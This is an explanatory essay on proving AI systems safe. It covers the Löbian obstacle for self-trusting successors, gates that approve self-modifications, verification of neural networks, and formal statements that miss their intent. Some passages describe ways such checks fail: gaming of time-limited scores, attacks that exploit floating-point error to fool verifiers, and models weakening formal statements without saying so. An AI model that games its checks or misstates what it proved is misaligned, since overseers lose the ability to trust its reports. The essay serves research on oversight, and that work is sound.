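The second step looks harmless, since the AI already acts on proofs in T. It could avoid this step by proving separately that each of the successor's future actions is safe, but then it would have to predict them. In a paper presented in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out that an AI able to predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. They call this the Vingean principle, and they call reasoning about a successor without such predictions "Vingean reflection". *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they had good reason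 to believe it was trying to win because they knew how it searched through possible games.

The AI therefore needs the second step as a general rule: for every statement P, if T proves P, then P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. If T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

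- Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P". Add "not P" to T as an extra axiom, and call the result U.
- U proves "not P". By the assumption, U therefore also proves that T does not prove P.
- Adding "not P" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves P. So in proving that T does not prove P, U has proved its own consistency.
- By Gödel's result, U must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

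Let P be "0 = 1". If T contained the general rule, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't contain the rule. Excluding a few peculiar statements from the rule isn't enough, because T can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions it already proves safe. So the AI can trust its successor's proofs only when it can prove the same conclusions itself in T. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

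Limiting the length of the successor's proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. For one fixed limit, the AI could check every text up to that length and confirm that none proves something false, but it would then be doing the successor's search in advance. For a claim that covers all limits at once, the obstacle is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) adapts from work by Andrew Critch.

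The bounded theorem can also be used to prove that programs will cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. The theorem shows that if the limit is large enough, both copies find such a proof and cooperate, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

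### A person who trusts the system can prove more

A person who trusts T can complete the three-step argument, but the AI can't because it may use only what T proves. This obstacle doesn't show that the successor is dangerous or that T is unreliable.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) turns this difference into a theorem that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. In the paper, a system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at a human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

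The simplest case adapts Turing's argument about the halting problem. It uses a program that runs forever if the AI answers that the program always stops, and stops otherwise. An accurate AI can't give that answer, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the AI is accurate can prove this in a few lines. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and finding routes through networks.

The theorem uses a very strict definition of human-level reasoning, which a system fails by missing a single contrived program. An AI could fail it and still outperform people on every program anyone needs to check. But the theorem shows that the people gain their advantage by assuming the AI is accurate. If that assumption is false, their proof establishes nothing about the program.

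### Why the generations run out

Since T can't prove that everything it proves is true, one might start the AI with a stronger system. Let T+1 be T together with the rule that whatever T proves is true. T+2 adds the same rule for T+1, and so on. An AI that reasons in T+3 can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T+2. That successor can approve one that uses T+1, which can approve one that uses T. This fourth version has no rule that lets it trust another version using T. Starting from T+1000 allows a thousand handovers before the chain stops.

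Combining infinitely many systems doesn't avoid the countdown either. A single system can include T+1, T+2, T+3 and all the rest, and prove that each of them is consistent. But the first successor has to use a particular one, such as T+5,000,000, and only finitely many steps remain after that. Mathematicians can extend the sequence of systems further with infinite ordinals, which continue counting beyond the whole numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

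Each successor can also prove less than the AI that handed over to it. In a well-known puzzle, a player cuts heads off a branching hydra, which grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for a hydra of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the rule that whatever arithmetic proves is true makes the general statement provable. If an AI gave up this rule when it handed over, its successor couldn't prove some things that the AI could, which would defeat the purpose of self-improvement.

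### Tiling agents

In their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a way for each agent in a chain to approve its successor without the successor having to use a weaker proof system. An agent's design "tiles" if the agent can approve successors with the same design. They found two constructions that work mathematically, but both have strange side effects.

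The first uses an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, in which each trusts the next. A naive version fails because the systems all have the same form, so T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a T₁ proof by raising every index by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it would then also trust itself, and Löb's theorem would make it inconsistent.

To block this argument, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attached a condition to each link. System *n* trusts the next system only if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, which is much stronger than arithmetic. For any particular *n*, a calculation confirms the condition, so every handover succeeds. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every *n*, so it can't complete the general argument that would make it trust itself.

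The chain never ends, and no version is weaker than the basic system T. However, T₀ proves that if the condition always held, T₀ would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that the condition fails somewhere, and so that standard set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes. An AI built this way could approve successors forever, but it would hold this false belief about set theory.

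The second construction adds a symbol *k* for a whole number about which the system has no information. If *k* is above zero and the successor has proved that a plan is safe for *k* steps, the parent may conclude that the plan is safe for *k* − 1 steps. From outside the system, *k* can be taken to be arbitrarily large, so trust does not end at any fixed generation. But it is unclear what an AI would be assuming about the world if it based its decisions on *k*.

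Löb's theorem does not rule out an endless chain of equally capable reasoners, although nobody would want to build an AI on either system. Fallenstein and Soares concede, in the abstract MIRI published, that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, doesn't reflect the Vingean principle at all.

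### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns systems that treat a statement as proved or not proved, but an AI that assigns probabilities to statements might be able to trust itself approximately. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz explored this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013).

A system that knows its own probabilities exactly also runs into a paradox. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the probability is below one half, the system must be certain that the sentence is true, so the probability should be 1. If the probability is one half or more, the system must be certain that the sentence is false, so the probability should be 0. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by letting the system know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. The sentence then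 gets a probability of exactly one half, and the system can't tell whether the true value is slightly below that. They proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but no real computer could compute it.

Another difficulty is that ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. In a research agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out where the ball will come out. Similarly, an AI may know its successor's code and still be unable to work out what that code will do.

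Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, sets a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. The prices are acceptable if no efficient betting program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. In the long run, an algorithm that meets this standard assigns sensible probabilities to many statements well before anyone proves them, and it trusts its own future beliefs.

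Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that this doesn't yet solve the problem of successors, because the guarantees apply in the long run and such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. Their own theorems concern agents that maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

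Demski and colleagues' first theorem is almost trivial, because the agent chooses all its future responses at once, so it never has to trust a later self. A more realistic theorem lets the agent make each decision when it comes up, knowing only that its later choices will follow the same rule, as the Vingean principle requires. This theorem assumes that each modification changes only one response to one observation, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best option as accurately as if it knew which option that was. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They call their results sketches.

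### Automatic approval of rewrites

AI systems already propose changes to themselves, such as a code patch, a new prompt or a newly trained set of weights. A test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer then accepts or rejects each change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no check that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

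Like the proofs about program safety, this one uses an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Requiring only a search that finds some improvement whenever a proposal contains one doesn't help, because the process that generates the proposals can include the same trick. Moser and colleagues formalized both results in Lean.

A gate can still block every bad update if it is allowed to reject good ones too. It can also block every bad update and accept every good one if the number of proposals is finite and "improvement" means a better score within a fixed running time, because it can then run every candidate. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which this time-limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. For example, each new version of a programming assistant might do better on hour-long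 tests but write code that is a little harder to maintain years later.

This also limits Yudkowsky's 2005 argument. Proof can prevent random errors from building up over a million rewrites. But if every proof uses the same slightly wrong measure of success, the error is in the same direction each time, and the losses can add up even though every proof is correct.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the undecidability of improvement and the Löbian obstacle as limits on self-improving systems. It proposes approximate trust in a successor over a limited period instead of exact self-verification.

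### Learned systems and statistical guarantees

The most obvious objection to the whole programme is that capable AI systems turned out to be trained neural networks, which don't derive their actions from axioms, so there is no system T in which they reason. Machine-learning researchers raised a version of this objection well before large language models. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of an October 2013 discussion that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had with Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

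Amodei imagined that Google would release a learned vision system within 10 or 20 years, and asked whether it could be part of a friendly AI. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with using such a system, as long as it formed beliefs and didn't make decisions. He worried about the parts that control self-modification, because an error in them could permanently change the AI's purpose.

Steinhardt preferred statistical guarantees to theorem-proving. Yudkowsky answered that he trusted them only under the conditions the statistics came from. A thousand successful trials are good evidence about the next trial of the same kind, but a system that has become far more intelligent or rewritten its own code is in a new situation. Steinhardt thought this contrast too sharp. He said that the world changes all the time and that a system that couldn't cope with change wouldn't become very capable.

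Both were partly right. Learned systems have become far more capable than most people expected in 2013, and they cope with many situations that their training didn't cover. But this is evidence about their competence, and Yudkowsky was worried about their goals. He argued that goals are different because "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against altered goals. An AI that expects objects to fall upwards will soon see its predictions fail. If someone changes a tenth of its goals and leaves the rest intact, it won't observe anything that shows the change was a mistake.

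He also denied wanting to prove theorems about the outside world. He said that logic suits transistors, but an AI has to reason about its surroundings with probabilities. The theorems would be about the AI's reasoning process, and might show that rewriting it doesn't make it worse. Only the core that handles self-modification would have to work like a theorem prover. This answers the charge that he mistook the world for a formal system, but it assumes that a capable AI has such a core. Steinhardt pointed out that the human brain has no small central part that makes the decisions. Nobody has found one in a large neural network either, and it is hard to prove anything useful about the weights directly.

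### Preserving a goal that may be wrong

A proof that an AI has good intentions would need a definition of good intentions, as Muehlhauser acknowledged in 2013. He expected this definition to be much harder to write than a security specification because it involves a lot of philosophy, and "humans are notoriously bad at philosophy".

One reply is that a proof about a successor only has to show that it has the same goal as its predecessor, not that the goal is good. In the 2013 discussion, Yudkowsky expected 10 per cent of the effort to go into a formula from which the AI would derive its goals, and 90 per cent into making sure that the formula kept working as the AI improved itself.

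But a method that preserves goals perfectly also preserves any mistakes in them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose goal seems to be making people happy but is actually making them smile. As long as it can cause smiles only by making people happy, no test reveals the difference. A more powerful version could produce smiles directly and would then have no reason to make people happy. A flawless chain of proofs would pass the wrong goal on to that version, and might make the goal harder to correct. So these proofs are valuable only if people get the goal right first or keep the ability to change it.

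### A top layer that never changes

Muehlhauser suggested in a footnote that nobody may need to verify a whole AI. Early advanced systems might be built in layers, with only the top control layer simple enough for formal proof. Learned components could then handle most tasks, while a small verified program allowed or blocked actions and rewrites.

If the top layer never changes, the Löbian obstacle mostly disappears. Its builders can prove once that the layer installs a component only with a valid proof in T that the component is safe. They trust T themselves, so the AI never has to prove that T is trustworthy. For instance, the top layer of the infusion pump could require every new dosing program to come with a proof that it stops at 10 milligrams. The AI could then replace the dosing program repeatedly without removing the limit. The obstacle would return if a new program had no such stop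 and relied on its own future proofs to choose safe doses, or if the AI had to approve a new top layer that reasons in T or in a stronger system.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin applies a similar idea to programming languages that let a running program inspect and change itself. Such programs have been very hard to reason about because even the meaning of their instructions can change while they run. Amin proposes that every modification should come with a proof, so that properties of the whole system remain provable, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth trying again.

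Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is much more pessimistic in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that is currently safe, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. A supervising AI doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

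That conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover every design. The pump's dosing program can keep changing its behaviour while the limit of 10 milligrams holds, because the top layer rejects any program without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards proof-carrying code and similar methods as sacrifices, since they give up some of the system's freedom to change. The top layer does restrict that freedom, because it also rejects safe programs that lack a proof. How much freedom a general AI would lose this way is an open question.

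A fixed layer can enforce only the rules that someone has managed to state. It can limit a dose, keep a program away from certain files or refuse a rewrite that comes without a proof. But it would need a learned component to judge whether a persuasive message manipulates its reader. The theorem would then guarantee that the AI never sends a message that this component labels as manipulative, whether or not the labels are correct.

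## Proofs about trained neural networks

A proof about a fixed control layer can leave out how the learned components work only if the layer's rules can be stated without referring to those components. When a rule depends on what a network recognizes, or when a network itself steers an aircraft, the proof has to cover the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training.

A network is easier to analyse than ordinary software in that it carries out a fixed calculation for each input and stops, so the halting problem does not arise. Proofs are still difficult because of the number of possible cases. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Weighted sums are easy to reason about, but each ReLU behaves in one of two ways, depending on the sign of its input. A network with 300 ReLUs therefore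 has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU behaviours, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Bounding every input at once

Suppose a tiny network computes *y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) − ReLU(*a*), where *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone wants to prove that *y* always exceeds 0.2. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out a range for each part of the formula:

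- 2*a* lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so 2*a* − *b* lies between 1.2 and 1.8. ReLU leaves these positive numbers alone.
- ReLU(*a*) lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
- *y* therefore lies between 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1 and 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9.

This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. For *y* to be as low as 0.1, *a* would have to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the second. A better method uses the fact that both terms contain the same *a*. Since both ReLUs receive positive numbers, *y* = (2*a* − *b*) − *a* = *a* − *b*, which lies between 0.3 and 0.7. This narrower range proves the property.

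Verifiers apply the same idea to whole layers, a technique called bound propagation. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) lists the shapes verifiers use to enclose a layer's possible values. A box gives each value its own range, as interval arithmetic does. A zonotope lets several values depend on the same unknown, as the second method does, but takes more computation.

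If a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, the verifier can consider the two cases separately. Suppose *a* can be as low as 0.1. Then 2*a* − *b* lies between −0.4 and 1.8, and interval arithmetic can show only that *y* is at least −1.1. If 2*a* − *b* is positive, then *a* is more than *b*/2 and *y* is *a* − *b*, so *y* is more than −*b*/2. Otherwise, *a* is at most *b*/2 and *y* is −*a*, so *y* is at least −*b*/2. Since *b* is at most 0.6, *y* is at least −0.3 in both cases. This method is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits the cases in which the bounds are too loose, and repeats until it settles every case or runs out of time.

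### Aircraft that must not collide

An exact method searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that produces a forbidden output, and proves the property if it shows that none exists. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Earlier dedicated tools had managed only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units.

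Katz and colleagues' program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, and at first allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when corrections are not enough. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so any method will probably take too long on some networks. In their experiments, however, the program could ignore many of the ReLUs.

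Katz and colleagues tested their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and courses of two aircraft, and output either "no conflict" or advice to turn. They proved, for instance, that the output is always "no conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "no conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

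Some of the original proof attempts took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three programs have now each settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

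ACAS Xu was a favourable case because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write "far away" as an inequality. But a theorem about one piece of advice doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how they move afterwards. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki, 2026) reports on a separate competition for this harder problem, in which tools analyse a network together with the device it controls.

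### How far the competitions have come

The verification competition has taken place every year since 2020. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It answered 94 per cent of the questions in the main track. A selection of its results shows how much the difficulty varies:

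| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice fits the distance and course | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, for photographs | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all of the pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
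| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives small changes in every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Drone controller | 275 | Controller is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |

VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, dates from 2014 and is tiny compared with a current language model. The difficulty depends on more than size, since the same tool left more than a third of the questions about the transformers undecided, even though those networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The competition's versions have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

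Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that sort small colour images into ten categories, a task on which ordinary networks score well above 95 per cent. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel labelled 84 per cent of the images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for 66 per cent of the images. For changes of 8/255, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

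One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, far more than the winner, but this result may be unreliable. The designers had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, so a wrong answer of "proved" would probably go undetected. The organizers also marked ten of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect.

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organizers marked as incorrect. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had written it in two months with Claude Code. Verifiers usually answer "proved" without providing a certificate, which is a proof that a separate program can check, so users have to trust a large and fast-changing program. The organizers eventually want to require certificates. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have built a certificate checker for Marabou, another network verifier.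 It relies on Farkas' lemma, by which any set of linear inequalities with no solution has a weighted sum that gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. The weights are the certificate, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round the result of each operation. The order of operations can therefore change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1. In standard double precision, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. It gets 1 if it does the subtraction first. Two machines may add the terms of a network's weighted sums in different orders, so the same weights can define slightly different functions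 on each.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point error in neural network verification. They efficiently found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks that caused another kind of verifier to give wrong answers.

Rounding rarely matters if the proof leaves a comfortable margin. In the first example, *y* is at least 0.3 and the property requires only 0.2, while the rounding errors in such a short calculation are less than a millionth. Rounding is more likely to matter when a bound is only just sufficient, or when someone has chosen the weights to magnify the errors. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, or by analysing the program that runs the network instead of the mathematical formula. *Floating-Point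 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs with known answers for verifiers that analyse the program.

The 2026 competition had to compromise. A counterexample overrules another tool's proof only if one fixed reference program reproduces the violation exactly. If the program's result only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but a tool that claimed a proof can get points too. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict in such borderline cases depends on the software that runs the network.

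### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A robustness proof usually covers only inputs close to one particular input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how accurate a model is over all its inputs. The proofs rely on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

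In one study, 151 small transformers were trained to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, they gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the input would multiply that total by more than 64.

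The weights implement a simple algorithm. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most attention. This let the researchers skip most of the cases. They proved that if such a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that combine them. Checking only the simpler inputs took about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every case, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95 per cent.

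Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs further by replacing parts of the model with simple approximations and assuming that everything left out would do as much damage as possible. These proofs took about 2²¹ operations, but even the best kind guaranteed an average of only 70 per cent, and some guaranteed almost nothing. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models that the approximations matched more closely.

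A proof can therefore also test an explanation. If an explanation sounds convincing but leaves much of the model unexplained, the guarantee becomes very weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare competing explanations of networks that had learned operations from abstract algebra. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the paper's new explanation gave a guarantee close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the method to a type of layer that earlier explanations of such networks had treated as a black box.

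All these networks perform small mathematical tasks in which the right answer is exactly defined. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that people have had to write them by hand. This may become less of an obstacle now that language models write millions of lines of proof.

A second obstacle, which is harder to remove, is that every approximation leaves a small error, and without information about how the errors interact, a proof has to allow for the worst case. For example, 1,000 errors of 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to only about 0.3 if their signs are random, because they mostly cancel. In one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation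 for why the errors in a network cancel. If so, even a better proof writer couldn't find a short proof.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, has worked on this idea since its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, which proposes "heuristic arguments". These estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone points out a connection between them. For example, the estimate for the average of a product is the product of the averages, unless an argument shows that the two factors tend to rise together. Unlike a valid proof, such an estimate can be overturned by a new argument.

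It is hard to say what makes a good estimate of this kind. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that an ideal method should be unable to predict its own errors, because it could correct any it predicted. The paper also describes two estimation problems that present barriers to building an accurate method.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights more accurately than by running it on random inputs. *Low probability estimation* describes the underlying conjecture that anything one can estimate by sampling can be estimated at least as well by analysing the network's structure. The practical interest is in rare events, because a million random tests will almost certainly miss a catastrophic behaviour that occurs on one input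 in a billion.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, for each layer, the averages of the values, how strongly they vary together and, if more accuracy is needed, finer corrections. It never runs the network on an input. For networks of a fixed depth with *n* units in each layer, they proved that the method can be faster than sampling by a factor of *n* when the required accuracy is high. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

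The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an even larger advantage for rare events. Sampling *N* inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in *N*. With a similar amount of computation, the paper's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that to within 30 per cent.

The same article explains that the method doesn't yet work on trained networks because it tracks only the simplest patterns in each layer's values, and training can make specific, more complicated patterns important. ARC hopes to give the method "advice" about which patterns to track and to update this advice at every step of training. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, its executive director, puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent.

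Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) succeeds, an estimate is weaker evidence than a proof. Someone who distrusts a proof can run another checker, but no checker can confirm that a heuristic argument has overlooked nothing important. This matters because ARC wants to train models until their estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. Such training could produce a model whose estimate is low because the method misses the danger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* therefore calls for a method that stays accurate under such training. It also calls for a mathematical function that scores how good a model's outputs are, so ARC's approach still needs a specification even though it gives up proof.

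### Turning a network into code

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose avoiding proofs about weights. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then extract the learned algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code. A machine would prove that the code meets its specification, and people would use the code instead of the network. As with proof-carrying code, nobody would have to trust the network or the extraction.

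Tegmark and others tested the extraction step in 2024 with MIPS, a system that turned small trained networks into Python programs. It succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. *BlockCert* (2025) is less ambitious. It replaces parts of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight language model, with extracted versions and measures how far their outputs differ from the originals on recorded prompts. A theorem checked in Lean then combines these differences into a limit on the whole model's error. But the theorem assumes a limit on how much each part can magnify an error, and the measured differences hold only for the kind of text that was recorded, so *BlockCert* makes no claim about all possible inputs.

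The proposal depends on whether a network's skill has a short description. The rule for finding the largest of four numbers fits in one sentence, but a network's ability to recognize pedestrians may depend on millions of small regularities in how people look. Writing those out in Python would produce a program as hard to verify as the weights. For tasks with a short algorithm and a clear specification, it is now easier to have a language model write the code and its proof directly, as one did for the zlib library. Extraction would be most valuable for skills that nobody knows how to program, but these usually lack a specification.

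### Small changes in pixels and the same scene

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most work in the field concerned small changes to an image's pixels, as many of the competition's problems still do. But people want a car's camera to recognize a pedestrian whenever a person looking at the same scene would.

A change of 1/255 moves each colour value by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. Many pixels change far more when a cloud covers the sun or the camera moves by a centimetre, although a person still sees the same street. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns camera movement, but only of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

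Allowing larger changes can make the property cover pictures that should get different labels. In fog, a distant pedestrian may differ from the background by only eight steps. A property that allows every pixel to change by eight steps then also covers the picture without the pedestrian, and requires the network to give both pictures the same label. This limit would still be too small to cover the change caused by a passing cloud. The property also does not require the original label to be right, so a network that always mistakes a certain pedestrian for a lamp post could satisfy it.

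Some researchers choose the set of inputs by meaning instead. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, software altered words and letters, and a language model rephrased whole sentences. Another network turned each version into a list of 30 numbers, and the property covered the smallest box containing all of these lists. The choice of set can change the result. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) could tell two components of a small language model apart using sets built from paraphrases, but not using a standard set of small numerical changes.

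These sets are closer to what people mean by "the same", but they depend on the software that produced them. A paraphrase that the language model didn't produce may lie outside the box, and the box also contains points that don't correspond to any sentence.

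## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

Formulas about pixels fail to capture "the same scene" partly because nobody can define that idea exactly. People and AI systems also misstate ideas that have an exact meaning. These mistakes are easier to study because hardly anyone disputes them once someone points them out.

Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives two lines of Lean stating that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is different from *c*ⁿ. Many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1, which would make this Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean starts them at 0, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero fixes the statement.

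### False, weak and empty statements

A false statement does fairly little harm, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of it. Someone who tries to prove Buzzard's version will fail, look for the reason and probably notice the zeros. A false statement becomes dangerous if a later proof assumes it, since anything follows from a falsehood.

A statement that is true but too weak is harder to notice because the proof succeeds, often more easily than expected. In the Lean Zulip chat archive (2022), users complained that AI researchers had reported solving olympiad problems when the formal versions were much weaker than the real ones. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a mathematician using an imaginary AI tool for proving inequalities, which returns a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician wanted. Such an error may go unnoticed until somebody tries to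 use the theorem.

An "if-then" statement is vacuously true when its "if" part can never be true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which researchers gave a translation model the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model's Lean version made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean can prove the statement whatever number comes after "then". If *x* had been a real number, the statement would have been false and could not have been proved. The researchers found this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translation model they tested, and it was worst in the models that were best at translating correct statements.

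A statement can also look right but be wrong because of a definition it relies on. If a library's definition of "prime" included 1, a theorem about primes would read as intended but would be about a different set of numbers.

### Hundreds of papers and one enormous theorem

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. It said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was also sharing Lean formalizations of many of the proofs. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

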